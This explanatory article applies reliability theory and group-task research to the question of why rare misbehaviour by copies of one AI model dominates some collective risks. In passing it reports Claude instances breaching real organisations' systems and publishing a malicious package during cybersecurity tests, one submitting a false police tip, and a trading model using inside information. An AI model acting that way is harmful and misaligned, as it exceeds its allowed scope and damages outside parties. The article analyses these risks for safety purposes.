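# Worst-Member and Average-Member Outcomes in Populations of AI Agents

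## Worst-member and average-member outcomes: the basic distinction

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as searching the web, running code, sending messages or filling in forms. A company can run thousands of agents at once, all copies of the same model. Some outcomes go wrong if even one agent misbehaves, however well the others behave. For example, one agent is enough to leak a secret. Other outcomes depend on the majority or the average, so a few misbehaving agents make little or no difference. This distinction determines how far one can infer the safety of a large deployment from the good behaviour of its typical member.

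### One model, many instances

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training determines the weights, and they normally stay the same while the model is in use. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own input, history and task.

What counts as one instance is not obvious. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what the individual is in a language model, reviews the philosopher David Chalmers's candidates: the model, the physical instance (a piece of hardware running the model for a time), the virtual instance, and the thread (a sequence of virtual instances that carry on a conversation in turn). Hardware is a poor unit because one chip can process many conversations in parallel and several machines can contribute to a single conversation. For collective outcomes, the natural unit is whatever has its own conversation and takes its own actions, which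 is close to Chalmers's virtual instance or thread. Such an instance changes as its conversation grows, even though the model stays the same.

Instances with identical weights still behave differently, and a definition from Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, shows where the differences come from. They describe each agent $i$ by a policy

$$\pi_i : \mathcal{H}_i \to \Delta(\mathcal{A}_i),$$

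a rule that takes the agent's own history (what it has observed, the messages it has received, the actions it has taken) and returns a probability for each action open to it. Two agents can therefore part ways because their histories differ, or because the same history leaves several actions possible and chance picks among them.

In practice, agents with the same weights behave differently mostly because of their history, or context. On July 18, 2026, an instance of Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. An instance with the same weights but a different page would have had no homicide case to report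 on.

Chance enters through sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one at random, usually by the rule that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set out:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The operator chooses the temperature $T$. A higher value makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 7. The lower-scoring token comes up about once in 1,100 draws at $T = 1$ and about once in 34 at $T = 2$.

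On ordinary servers, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He and colleagues asked one model 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because servers group requests into batches, and the batch size varies with the load on the server. Batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. After the team rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size had no effect, all 1,000 texts were identical.

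An operator can thus remove the randomness, but the instances will run somewhat more slowly. They still need different contexts, because a thousand instances with the same input would only do the same job a thousand times.

### A password and a vote

A deviant member is an instance that does something its developers or users would not approve of, whether by mistake, by chance or on purpose. Suppose a population consists of 1,000 instances of one model, and each deviates with probability 0.001, independently of the others.

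In the first case, every instance holds the same database password, which it needs for its work, and deviating means giving the password away. In the second case, the 1,000 instances vote on a yes-or-no question, and deviating means voting for the wrong answer. The average rate of good conduct is 99.9% in both cases. The expected number of deviant members is also the same. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the standard formula, volume times failure rate, which here gives 1,000 × 0.1% = 1.

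That "one" is an average over many possible days. On about 37% of days nobody deviates, on another 37% exactly one instance does, and on the remaining 26% two or more do. The password is safe only on days of the first sort, so the chance that it leaks is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

The vote goes wrong only if at least 501 instances err on the same question. The probability of that is less than 10^-1200.

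Some cases fall between the two, where one deviant member does no harm but a handful do. For example, the operator might split the password into 1,000 pieces, one for each instance, so that any three pieces are enough to rebuild it. An outsider then needs three leaks. The table shows how quickly the risk falls as the required number of leaks rises, even though the members behave the same way.

| What goes wrong | Deviant members needed | Probability |
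|---|---|---|
| The shared password leaks | 1 | 63% |
| A password in pieces leaks, any three sufficing | 3 | 8% |
| A password in pieces leaks, any ten sufficing | 10 | about 1 in 9 million |
| The majority votes wrongly | 501 | less than 1 in 10^1203 |

The three kinds of outcome follow from this:

- A **worst-member outcome** is a collective result that is bad as soon as any one member misbehaves.
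- An **average-member outcome** is a collective result that depends on the mean, the median or the majority of members.
- A **threshold outcome** is a collective result that turns bad once deviant members pass some number or share between one and a majority.

A mean behaves like an average-member outcome only where something limits how far a single contribution can stray. If an operator averages price estimates from 1,000 instances, one estimate that is wrong by $100 moves the result by ten cents, but one that is wrong by $10 million moves it by $10,000. A median doesn't need such a limit, because making an extreme estimate more extreme doesn't change it.

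The figure for the vote also depends heavily on members erring independently. A vote among 1,000 instances is safe from a few deviant members, but not from an error that most of them share. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same inputs, as *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found for computer programs. Voters can also influence one another. When Huang and colleagues let agents discuss a question over several rounds, the majority's view tended to prevail even when the agent chairing the discussion had initially disagreed.

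### The kind belongs to the outcome

In the example, the instances that hold the password and the instances that vote could be the same ones, with the same failure rate, so it makes little sense to ask whether a population of agents is safe without specifying the task. If the failure rate rose a hundredfold, to 10%, a leak would be nearly certain, while the chance of a wrong majority would still be below 1 in 10^200. To reduce the risk of a leak to 1%, the operator would need instances that fail about once in 100,000 times, which is much more reliable than they need to be for the vote.

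*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) shows both kinds of outcome in one set of tests. Anthropic had been testing its Claude models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a mock computer system and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six in which a model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. The six runs breached three organisations, two of them through a single run each. In one of those two runs, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

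More than 99.99% of the runs passed without such an incident, but that did not help the three organisations. The runs were meant to measure how well the models can hack, and six unusual runs hardly affect a success rate taken over all 141,006. The breaches were therefore worst-member outcomes, while the success rate, taken from the same runs, was an average-member outcome. The case is not a clean example of one model in many copies, because it involved three different Claude models, and they ran without the monitoring that Anthropic puts around its public products. Anthropic also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That matters for choosing a remedy, but the breaches are still worst-member outcomes, because a member's mistaken view of its situation does not undo the harm it causes.

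### Two meanings of "worst member"

The phrase "worst member" can refer to the instance that was most likely to misbehave beforehand, or to the instance that turned out to have behaved worst. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, have a separate measure for each. Both start from the elicitation probability, the chance that a model shows a given behaviour when it receives one particular input. Write $p_i$ for the elicitation probability of the input that instance $i$ receives. The "worst-query risk" is the largest of these numbers,

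$$\max_i \, p_i,$$

and the "aggregate risk" is the probability that at least one of the $n$ instances does show the behaviour when each answers once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. In the password example, every input has an elicitation probability of 0.001, so the worst-query risk is also 0.001, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Suppose instead that 999 instances receive inputs that never lead to a leak, and the last receives one that always does, such as a cleverly worded request from a thief. The average elicitation probability is still 0.001, but the worst-query risk and the aggregate risk are now both 1.

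In the first population, small risks add up, so the operator has to make the model more reliable on every input or give fewer instances the password. In the second, the operator can remove the whole danger by finding and blocking the bad input. Real deployments presumably mix the two. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's review came from one exercise, whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. This looks like an input with an unusually high elicitation probability, but the probability is hard to estimate because Anthropic does not give the total number of runs of that exercise.

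Whether a worst-member outcome occurs depends on the member that turns out worst, and the probability that it occurs is the aggregate risk. The worst-query risk is a lower bound on the aggregate risk and can be far below it.

### The argument from typical behaviour

Much of the current optimism about AI safety is based on how models usually behave, and the case for it is serious. A model learns from human writing what people regard as good and bad, and further training pushes it towards the good. Every instance has the same weights, so an improvement reaches all of them. Heavier training has, on the whole, made models follow their developers' intentions better, although critics expected it to give them aims of their own. The blogger agarriga argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that the models are "really nice" and that the tools developers already have "will probably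 suffice". *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay by Jan Leike of Anthropic, reports results from automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke misconduct in another and a third judges the result. Successive Claude models did markedly better on these audits over six months of 2025, and after some fairly simple additions to the training data, one class of misconduct fell to essentially zero and stayed there. Leike does not think the work is finished, least of all for systems whose actions people can no longer follow. But if typical behaviour keeps improving and developers can repair faults as they find them, a large deployment of such a model ought to be safe too.

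People have attacked this conclusion from several sides. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, replied to an earlier pair of optimists that even an easy technical solution would leave the dangers of competition and poor coordination. The distinction between average-member and worst-member outcomes raises a narrower difficulty, because the last step of the argument holds for some outcomes and fails for others. In one experiment that agarriga cites, a model acting as a stock trader had the chance to use inside information. When its instructions strongly discouraged this, the rate of misconduct dropped to "nearly (but not exactly) 0%". An average-member outcome would be about the same if the rate were exactly zero, but a worst-member outcome depends on how close to zero the rate is and how many instances there are.

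Averages are also poor at distinguishing good models from better ones. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time and one that does so 99.99% of the time would look much alike on most tests. But if 1,000 instances share a password, the probability that at least one leaks it is 63% for the first model and 9.5% for the second. Training can produce this improvement. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the computer scientist Boaz Barak's blog, says that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but remain far from the reliability that high-stakes uses require. Running more instances can also cancel the improvement. If a company replaces the first model with the second and runs ten times as many instances, all with the same password, the probability of a leak is 63% again.

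## Series, parallel and k-out-of-n systems

Engineers had the same problem with machines built from many parts. During the Second World War, a German group developing the V-1 missile used high-quality parts and worked carefully, yet the first ten missiles reportedly all failed. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, they either exploded on the launching pad or came down too soon, in the English Channel. Robert Lusser, a consultant to the group, worked out the rule behind such failures. If a machine works only when every part works, and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities. A machine with 1,000 parts that each work 99.9% of the time therefore works about 37% of the time. This is also the chance that 1,000 instances all keep a shared password secret for a day.

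### The structure function

Reliability theory uses a structure function to describe how a system depends on its parts. In the standard definition, which Huseby and Dahl, in *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications*, give for students at the University of Oslo, each of the $n$ components has a state $x_i$. The state is 1 if the component works and 0 if it has failed. The structure function takes all the component states and returns the state of the system, again 1 or 0:

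$$\varphi : \{0,1\}^n \to \{0,1\}$$

For a population of AI agents, $x_i = 0$ can stand for a deviant member and $\varphi = 0$ for a bad collective result.

A series system works only if every component works, so its state is the minimum of the component states. A parallel system works as long as at least one component does, so its state is the maximum:

$$\varphi_{\text{series}} = \min_i x_i = \prod_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \varphi_{\text{parallel}} = \max_i x_i = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - x_i)$$

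The shared password is a series system. If the operator instead splits the password into 1,000 pieces and an outsider needs all of them, the system is parallel, because one instance that withholds its piece is enough to protect the password.

The theory assumes that repairing a component never makes the system worse. Huseby and Dahl prove that every such system, unless its state never changes, lies between series and parallel. A series system works only when all its components work, in which case every other such system works too. A parallel system fails only when all its components fail, in which case every other such system also fails. A worst-member outcome behaves like a series system, so no other structure tolerates deviant members less.

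A yes-or-no vote satisfies the assumption, but an average of price estimates may not. If one estimate is $100 too high and another is $100 too low, the errors cancel, and correcting only one of them makes the average worse. For such outcomes one needs the estimates themselves, not just a list of which members were right.

K-out-of-n systems lie between series and parallel systems. Textbooks usually count working components, so a k-out-of-n system works if at least $k$ of its $n$ components do. Counting failures is easier for deviant members, so here a k-out-of-n failure happens once $k$ components have failed. The series system has $k = 1$, the parallel system has $k = n$, and a majority vote among 1,000 instances has $k = 501$. The password in pieces, which three leaks are enough to reveal, has $k = 3$ here but is a 998-out-of-1,000 system in a textbook, because at least 998 instances must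 keep their pieces secret.

The label also depends on whose success one counts. A thief who asks all 1,000 instances for the shared password needs only one to give it away, so the same population is a parallel system for the thief. Huseby and Dahl call such systems dual, meaning that one works exactly when the other fails.

### From one member's risk to the collective risk

Suppose that each member deviates with probability $p$, independently of the rest (shared errors would change the results). All $n$ members behave well with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the risk in a series system is

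$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx np.$$

The approximation is accurate when $np$ is small, and it never understates the risk. For 1,000 members with $p = 0.00001$, it gives 1%, and the exact figure is 0.995%. With $p = 0.001$, it gives 100%, but the exact figure is about 63%.

For larger $k$, one adds up the probabilities of every number of deviant members from $k$ upwards. If $D$ is the number of deviant members,

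$$P(D \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

The binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{j}$ counts the ways to choose which $j$ members deviate. The table applies the formula to 1,000 members, first with the failure rate used so far and then with one-tenth of that rate.

| Deviant members needed | Risk at $p = 0.001$ | Risk at $p = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.47% |
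| 3 | 8% | 0.015% |
| 5 | 0.4% | about 1 in 13 million |
| 10 | about 1 in 9 million | about 1 in 4 × 10^16 |

The better model cuts the risk of one leak by a factor of about 7, the risk of three by about 500 and the risk of five by almost 50,000. When $np$ is small, the risk is roughly $(np)^k / k!$, so cutting each member's failure probability tenfold cuts the risk by a factor of about $10^k$. Better members therefore reduce the risk by the smallest factor in the series case ($k = 1$), where the risk is highest.

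Adding members also affects the structures differently. The next table gives the highest failure rate per member that keeps the collective risk at 1%.

| What it takes for the outcome to go wrong | 1,000 members | 1,000,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 deviant member | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| 10 deviant members | 0.41% | 0.00041% |
| 1% of the members | 0.41% | 0.98% |
| More than half of the members | 46% | 49.9% |

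In a series system with a million members, each member must fail no more than about once in 100 million times. A threshold of ten failures allows a higher rate per member, but that rate still has to fall in proportion to population size. At the original rate of 0.001, a million members would include about a thousand deviant ones, so the system would almost certainly reach the threshold.

If the threshold is a share of the population, growth makes the requirement easier to meet. Chance can push the share of deviant members well above $p$ in a small population, but in a large one the share stays close to $p$. In a population of a million, deviant members are unlikely to form a majority even if $p$ is only slightly below one half. For an operator who plans to run many more instances, whether the threshold is a fixed number or a share may matter more than how high it is today.

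### Minimal cut sets

Real systems often mix these structures. For example, some instances may hold the whole password while others hold only pieces. Reliability engineers analyze such mixtures with cut sets. Rausand's *Structure Analysis*, a set of slides that accompanies a widely used textbook, defines a cut set as a set of components whose failure is enough to make the system fail. A cut set is minimal if removing any one component leaves a set that is no longer a cut set.

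The system fails exactly when all the components of at least one minimal cut set have failed. If $K_1, K_2, \dots$ are the minimal cut sets, then

$$\varphi(x) = \min_j \, \max_{i \in K_j} x_i.$$

Every system of this kind is a series arrangement of its minimal cut sets, with the components inside each cut set arranged in parallel.

Minimal cut sets give an exact test of which kind an outcome is. An outcome is a worst-member outcome for the whole population if every member is a minimal cut set by itself. If only some members are, it is a worst-member outcome with respect to those members, and the others matter only in combination. The shared password has 1,000 minimal cut sets of one instance each. For the password in pieces, any three instances form a minimal cut set, so there are 166,167,000 of them. For the vote, each minimal cut set contains 501 instances.

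Cut sets also give a quick estimate of the risk. For independent members, Huseby and Dahl derive the bound

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \sum_j \prod_{i \in K_j} p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the failure probability of member $i$. One multiplies the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adds up the results. For the shared password, this gives $np$ again. When failures are rare, the bound is close to the true risk, and the smallest cut sets usually account for most of it.

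Suppose 10 instances hold the whole password and 990 hold pieces, any three of which are again enough to reconstruct it. At $p = 0.001$, the chance that at least three pieces leak is 7.8%, and the chance that at least one of the ten leaks the whole password is 1.0%. At $p = 0.0001$, these chances fall to 0.015% and 0.10%. As the model improves, most of the remaining risk therefore comes from the 1% of instances that hold the whole password, so the operator should look first at which instances those are.

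A component that people don't think of as a member can also be a cut set. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, studied a system in which three language models read the same official page about a chemical and list its hazard codes. A program then keeps each code that a majority of the models report. Two models can bring the vote down if they omit the same code, but the voting program can do it alone. If $\theta_V$ is the probability that the program fails and $\Phi$ the probability that at least two models fail, the risk for the system is

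$$\theta_{\text{sys}} = \theta_V + (1 - \theta_V)\,\Phi.$$

Adding models can reduce $\Phi$, but the total never falls below $\theta_V$. The formula slightly overestimates failure, because the vote still finds both codes when two models each omit a different one. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the voting program failed on 5% of pages, the system would lose most of its advantage over the middle one of the three models.

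In their test, on chemicals with two or more hazard codes, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the middle one failed in 7 of 69 and the weakest failed in 30 of 70. The vote failed in 1 of 70, so it protected the user from the weakest model but was not clearly better than using the best model alone. The single failure happened after a server error removed the middle model from the vote. The rule then required both remaining models to report a code, and one of them left a code out. Losing one member turned a system that could tolerate an omission into a series system, and any voting rule with this fallback has the same weakness. The failure rates are rough because the test covered only nine chemicals.

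### The weakest link

The state of a series system is the minimum of its members' states, so a worst-member outcome that has already happened can be correctly described by looking at the most deviant member. Estimating risk beforehand in the same way can give a badly wrong answer.

*Component/Part Application Analysis* (1977) describes how engineers used to compare electronic systems to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. According to an account by Bazovsky, repeated on the website Technocrazed, the designers who eventually arrived at Lusser's rule first assumed that their system would be as reliable as its least reliable component. This was too optimistic, because stronger components sometimes failed when the weakest one held. They then tried the average of the components' reliabilities, which was even less accurate.

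The comparison works for an actual chain because the same load pulls on every link. A load too small to break the weakest link cannot break the others. But when components fail independently, each adds its own risk.

Consider 1,000 instances that share a password. Of these, 999 leak it with probability 0.0001, and one, which perhaps has to read messages from strangers, leaks it with probability 0.05. The chance of at least one leak is

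$$1 - 0.9999^{999} \times 0.95 \approx 0.14.$$

The exposed instance is 500 times as likely to leak as any of the others, but alone it would create a risk of only 5%, compared with 9.5% for the 999 ordinary instances together. Someone who judged this population by its worst member would underestimate the risk of a leak by almost two thirds.

The worst member dominates when its own risk exceeds the combined risk of all the others. In this example, its probability of leaking would have to be above 9.5%, or there would have to be about 500 ordinary instances or fewer. Weakest-link reasoning therefore suits short chains with one clearly inferior member, and would be a poor guide to a deployment of a thousand or a million instances. *Weak-Link Optimization for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Collaboration* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to small teams of AI agents that work one after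 another, and gives extra attempts to the agent predicted to be weakest. If three agents in such a team each fail 2% of the time and a fourth fails 20% of the time, and any failure spoils the result, the team fails about 25% of the time, mostly because of the fourth.

Which member accounts for most of the risk and which is most worth improving are separate questions. Huseby and Dahl measure a component's importance by the probability that the others behave in a way that makes the system's state depend on it. In a series system, this is the probability that all the others work, and it is always highest for the least reliable component. But the differences can be small. In the example, it is 90% for the exposed instance and 86% for an ordinary one, so reducing the failure probability of either by the same amount lowers the risk of a leak almost equally. The exposed instance has more room for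 improvement. If the operator shields it from strangers' messages and this lowers its failure rate to the ordinary one, the risk of a leak falls from 14% to 9.5%. Halving the failure rate of the 999 others would achieve nearly the same, and since they are copies of one model, a single round of training might be enough.

The average failure rate can help predict a system's reliability if one also takes the number of members into account. Todinov (2023), in *Can system reliability be predicted from average component reliabilities?*, shows that using the average for every component always makes a series system look at least as reliable as it is. In one of his examples, 71% of a company's valves open on command, so three valves in series should all open 36% of the time. But if the valves come from three workshops with success rates of 96%, 86% and 31%, and a pipeline uses one valve from each,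 the true figure is 26%. With rates of 77%, 70% and 66%, the error almost disappears. Using the average makes a parallel system look less reliable than it is.

For a series system, this result and the cut-set bound together confine the risk to a range. If $\bar{p}$ is the members' average failure probability,

$$1 - (1 - \bar{p})^n \;\le\; P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \min(1,\, n\bar{p}).$$

In the example with the exposed instance, $n\bar{p}$ is about 0.15, and the failure probability can only range from 13.9% to 15.0%. So when the total risk is low, an operator who knows the true average can estimate this probability well without knowing which members are worst. When $n\bar{p}$ is 1, the range widens to between 63% and 100%, and the result depends on whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in a few members.

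A bad member can also matter for a threshold outcome. If the same 1,000 instances hold only pieces, and an outsider needs three of them, the risk is about 1 in 2,600, compared with about 1 in 6,500 if the exposed instance were an ordinary one. The exposed instance multiplies the risk by about 2.5, compared with 1.5 for the shared password, because once it leaks, only two more leaks are needed. The risk is still far smaller than with the shared password, but an operator who relies on a threshold also has reason to look for unusually exposed members.

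## Group tasks decided by the best, the worst or the average member

Social psychologists came across the same distinction while trying to explain why groups often achieve less than they could. In *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, Steiner (1966) complained that researchers had often confused what groups accomplish with what they can accomplish. What a group can accomplish depends on how the task combines its members' contributions. Steiner classified tasks partly by this combining rule in the 1972 book *Group Process and Productivity*.

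*Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) gives an invented example in which one person can pull 100 kg and a group of four pulls 105 kg. The group has beaten the individual but done much worse than it could have, because four people should manage about 400 kg. Four climbers on one rope, however, can only go as fast as the slowest of them, so nobody would expect them to climb four times as fast as one person.

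### Five combining rules

A group's potential is what it would achieve if it combined its members' contributions perfectly. The table shows the potential for each of Steiner's five task types and how it changes as the group grows.

| Task | The group's potential | Example | Effect of adding members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of the contributions | Pulling a weight | Rises in proportion |
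| Compensatory | The average of the judgements | Guessing an animal's weight | Errors cancel, but ever more slowly |
| Disjunctive | The best member's result | Solving a puzzle | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Conjunctive | The weakest member's result | Climbing on one rope | Falls |
| Discretionary | Depends on the rule the group chooses | Choosing between a vote and an expert's answer | Depends on the rule |

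Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck leave out compensatory tasks, but *Task performance*, a set of notes from the University of Oregon, lists all five types.

In a disjunctive task, the first few members matter most. If each has an independent 50% chance of solving a problem, a third member raises the chance that somebody solves it from 75% to 87.5%, but a twenty-first makes almost no difference. In a conjunctive task, each new member might be the weakest yet and lower the group's result. A group can reduce this risk when the work can be divided. In a climbing team, for example, strong climbers can go first on a difficult stretch, fix ropes and help the others over it. An operator of AI agents can similarly keep a password away from the instances that read messages from strangers.

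A task's type depends on both the problem and how the group works on it. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, apply Steiner's types to teams of language models, classifying the rule that combines the answers rather than the problem. When several agents attempt the same mathematics problem and a reliable checker picks out any correct answer, the task is disjunctive. If each agent does one step and every later step builds on it, the task is conjunctive.

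### Causing a harm and preventing it

Steiner's terms are easy to misapply to harms because, like "series" and "parallel", they depend on which outcome counts as success. If 1,000 instances share a password, leaking it is a disjunctive task, since one instance is enough, while keeping it secret is a conjunctive task, or in engineers' terms a series system, since every instance has to succeed. Large groups do well at disjunctive tasks, which here means that adding instances makes a leak more likely, but someone who hears the risk called "disjunctive" could conclude that it makes the password safer.

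If people work on a puzzle independently, the chance that a group contains at least one solver follows the same formula as the chance of at least one leak. According to *Enhancing Team Performance*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, real groups generally solve fewer puzzles than the formula predicts. One reason is that the person with the right answer has to convince the others. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study of three-person US Air Force crews. One crew in ten failed to adopt the correct solution when the pilot had found it before the discussion, compared with one in three when the lower-ranking gunner had found it.

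An instance can leak a password without convincing any other member. The failures of persuasion that make human groups worse at solving puzzles therefore don't prevent leaks, unless the operator requires other members to agree before an instance can act.

Steiner's list has no separate type for a threshold outcome, such as a password split into pieces that is revealed after three leaks. It is also unclear which type a vote belongs to. Fortuna and Bertalanič treat voting as a way of carrying out a disjunctive task, because the team has to settle on one answer. For counting deviant members, however, a yes-or-no vote is an average-member outcome, because the majority's choice is the median of the votes when yes counts as 1 and no as 0.

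Economists call the two extremes "weakest link" and "best shot". Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied public goods, which benefit a whole community whoever pays for them. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets the smallest amount that any member provides; under the best-shot rule, it gets the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates both with a city's defences. If attackers can cross a wall at its lowest point, the city's safety depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best shot.

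The economic models concern how much effort people choose to make. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing member. Varian shows that adding members who differ in their willingness to make an effort makes such a system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very unwilling. If the members are identical, adding more doesn't change reliability. But adding copies of one model to a series system makes it less reliable even if they are all equally careful, because each copy is another chance for something to go wrong.

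### Why majorities and averages protect

The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed how voting can protect a group from the errors of individual members. Suppose $n$ members vote on a yes-or-no question and each is right with probability $q$, independently of the others. If $q$ is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

A more general result, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how fast this happens. It limits the probability that the average of $n$ independent results, each either 0 or 1, falls short of its expected value by a given amount. The expected share of correct votes is $q$, and the majority can go wrong only if the actual share falls to one half or below, a shortfall of at least $q - \tfrac{1}{2}$. Therefore

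$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-2n\left(q-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2}.$$

The number of members is in the exponent, so each additional member multiplies the upper limit by the same factor. The table compares this limit with the actual probability for voters who are right 60% of the time.

| Voters | Probability of a wrong majority | Upper limit from the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 25% | 80% |
| 101 | 2.1% | 13% |
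| 1,001 | about 1 in 12 billion | about 1 in 500 million |

If the same 1,001 instances shared a password and each leaked it 40% of the time, the password would certainly get out. But Condorcet's theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 1,001 voters is right only once in 12 billion votes. So when most members are inclined to make the same error, adding voters makes that error more likely.

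Averages protect because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that members' errors are independent, have an average of zero and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The mean of $n$ estimates then has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If single estimates of a price are typically off by $100, the mean of 1,000 of them is typically off by about $3. The best-known demonstration is the British scientist Francis Galton's 1907 analysis of visitors' guesses of the weight of an ox at a fair. The guesses varied widely, but their median was within 0.8% of the true weight, as Fortuna and Bertalanič recount. If everyone had guessed 10% too high, however, collecting more guesses would not have reduced the error.

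### Means and medians

Galton's choice of the median matters when members can submit any number, because a single estimate can then move the mean without limit. Corrupt members can do the same to the median only if they make up about half the group.

The median of 1,001 estimates is the 501st when they are ranked from lowest to highest. If 500 members report absurdly high prices, the median is still the highest honest estimate. If 501 members do so, the median is one of their prices.

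The next table shows the cases in between. The honest estimates follow a normal distribution around the true price with a standard deviation of $100, and each corrupt member reports a price $1 million too high.

| Corrupt members out of 1,001 | Typical error of the mean | Typical shift in the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | less than $1 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $1 |
| 100 | $100,000 | $14 |
| 400 | $400,000 | $96 |
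| 500 | $500,000 | $300 |
| 501 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the corrupt members reported prices $1 billion too high, the errors of the mean would grow a thousandfold, while the median would change only in the last row. Steiner's label "compensatory" covers both the mean and the median, but a mean of unlimited estimates is vulnerable to a worst-member outcome. To prevent this, an operator can use the median or cap each estimate before averaging. However, when all members are honest and their errors follow a normal distribution, the median requires about 57% more estimates to be as precise as the mean.

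A geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates, is between the two. If one of 30 estimates is a million times too high and the others are exactly right, the ordinary mean is about 33,000 times too high and the geometric mean is only about 1.6 times too high. A single member can still move the geometric mean without limit, but only with a far more extreme estimate.

### Teams of identical models

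Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how much language models gain from larger teams. They tested 13 models with publicly available weights, all small by current standards, in teams of up to 30. On five sets of questions about mathematics, science and general knowledge, each team's answer was the most common answer among its members. On a sixth set, which asked for rough estimates of quantities in physics, geography and population, the team's answer was the geometric mean of its members' estimates.

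Increasing the number of agents from one to 30 raised the chance that at least one had the right answer by 5 to 20 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that chance rose from 34.3% to 54.4%. The accuracy of the agents' vote barely rose, by 0.3 to 1.3 points depending on the set, when the number of agents went from two to 30.

This is consistent with Condorcet, because the agents in a team were copies of one model and tended to be right or wrong on the same questions. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly 95% of the time and the other half correctly 5% of the time. One agent scores 50% on average. With 30 agents, the vote is almost always right on the easy half and almost always wrong on the hard half, so the score is still about 50%, but the chance that at least one agent is right rises to 89%. Fortuna and Bertalanič used each model's spread of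 answers to a question to predict how accurate votes would be, with an average error of about half a point.

The gains may be small partly because the prompts asked for an answer before any reasoning. Two models reasoned first anyway, and the accuracy of their votes rose by 7.2 and 2.8 points as the group grew from one agent to 30. Every other model changed by a point or less in either direction. When agents could see one another's answers and revise their own, accuracy on GSM8K rose by about 26.5 points, but seeing one other agent's answer helped as much as seeing 29. Much of this gain probably came from a second chance to think, though the experiment did not test agents that revised their answers without seeing any others.

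Averaging improved the estimates only slightly. Teams of five had an error about 6% smaller than a single agent's, and teams of 30 did hardly any better. Fortuna and Bertalanič attribute about 87% of the squared error to biases that all copies of a model shared on a given question, which averaging cannot remove. Many of the reference answers were implausible, but the pattern was the same after the researchers removed the doubtful ones. A team of five different models did better. Its error was about 26% smaller than its average member's and also smaller than its best member's.

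When any one member can cause a harm, the risk depends on the chance that at least one agent succeeds. If only a few copies in 30 find a way to break into a computer, a vote would usually reject their answer. But if each agent can act alone, one successful copy is enough to cause the harm, so the 5 to 20 points that the vote failed to capture would be added risk.

Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test conjunctive tasks, the type that corresponds to preventing such a harm. They suggest that large software projects and long office tasks are conjunctive, at least when a failure at any stage ruins the result. Their experiments support the claim that copies of a model gain little from voting or averaging, but don't measure how quickly a team becomes less reliable when every member has to succeed.

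### Discussion and the average member

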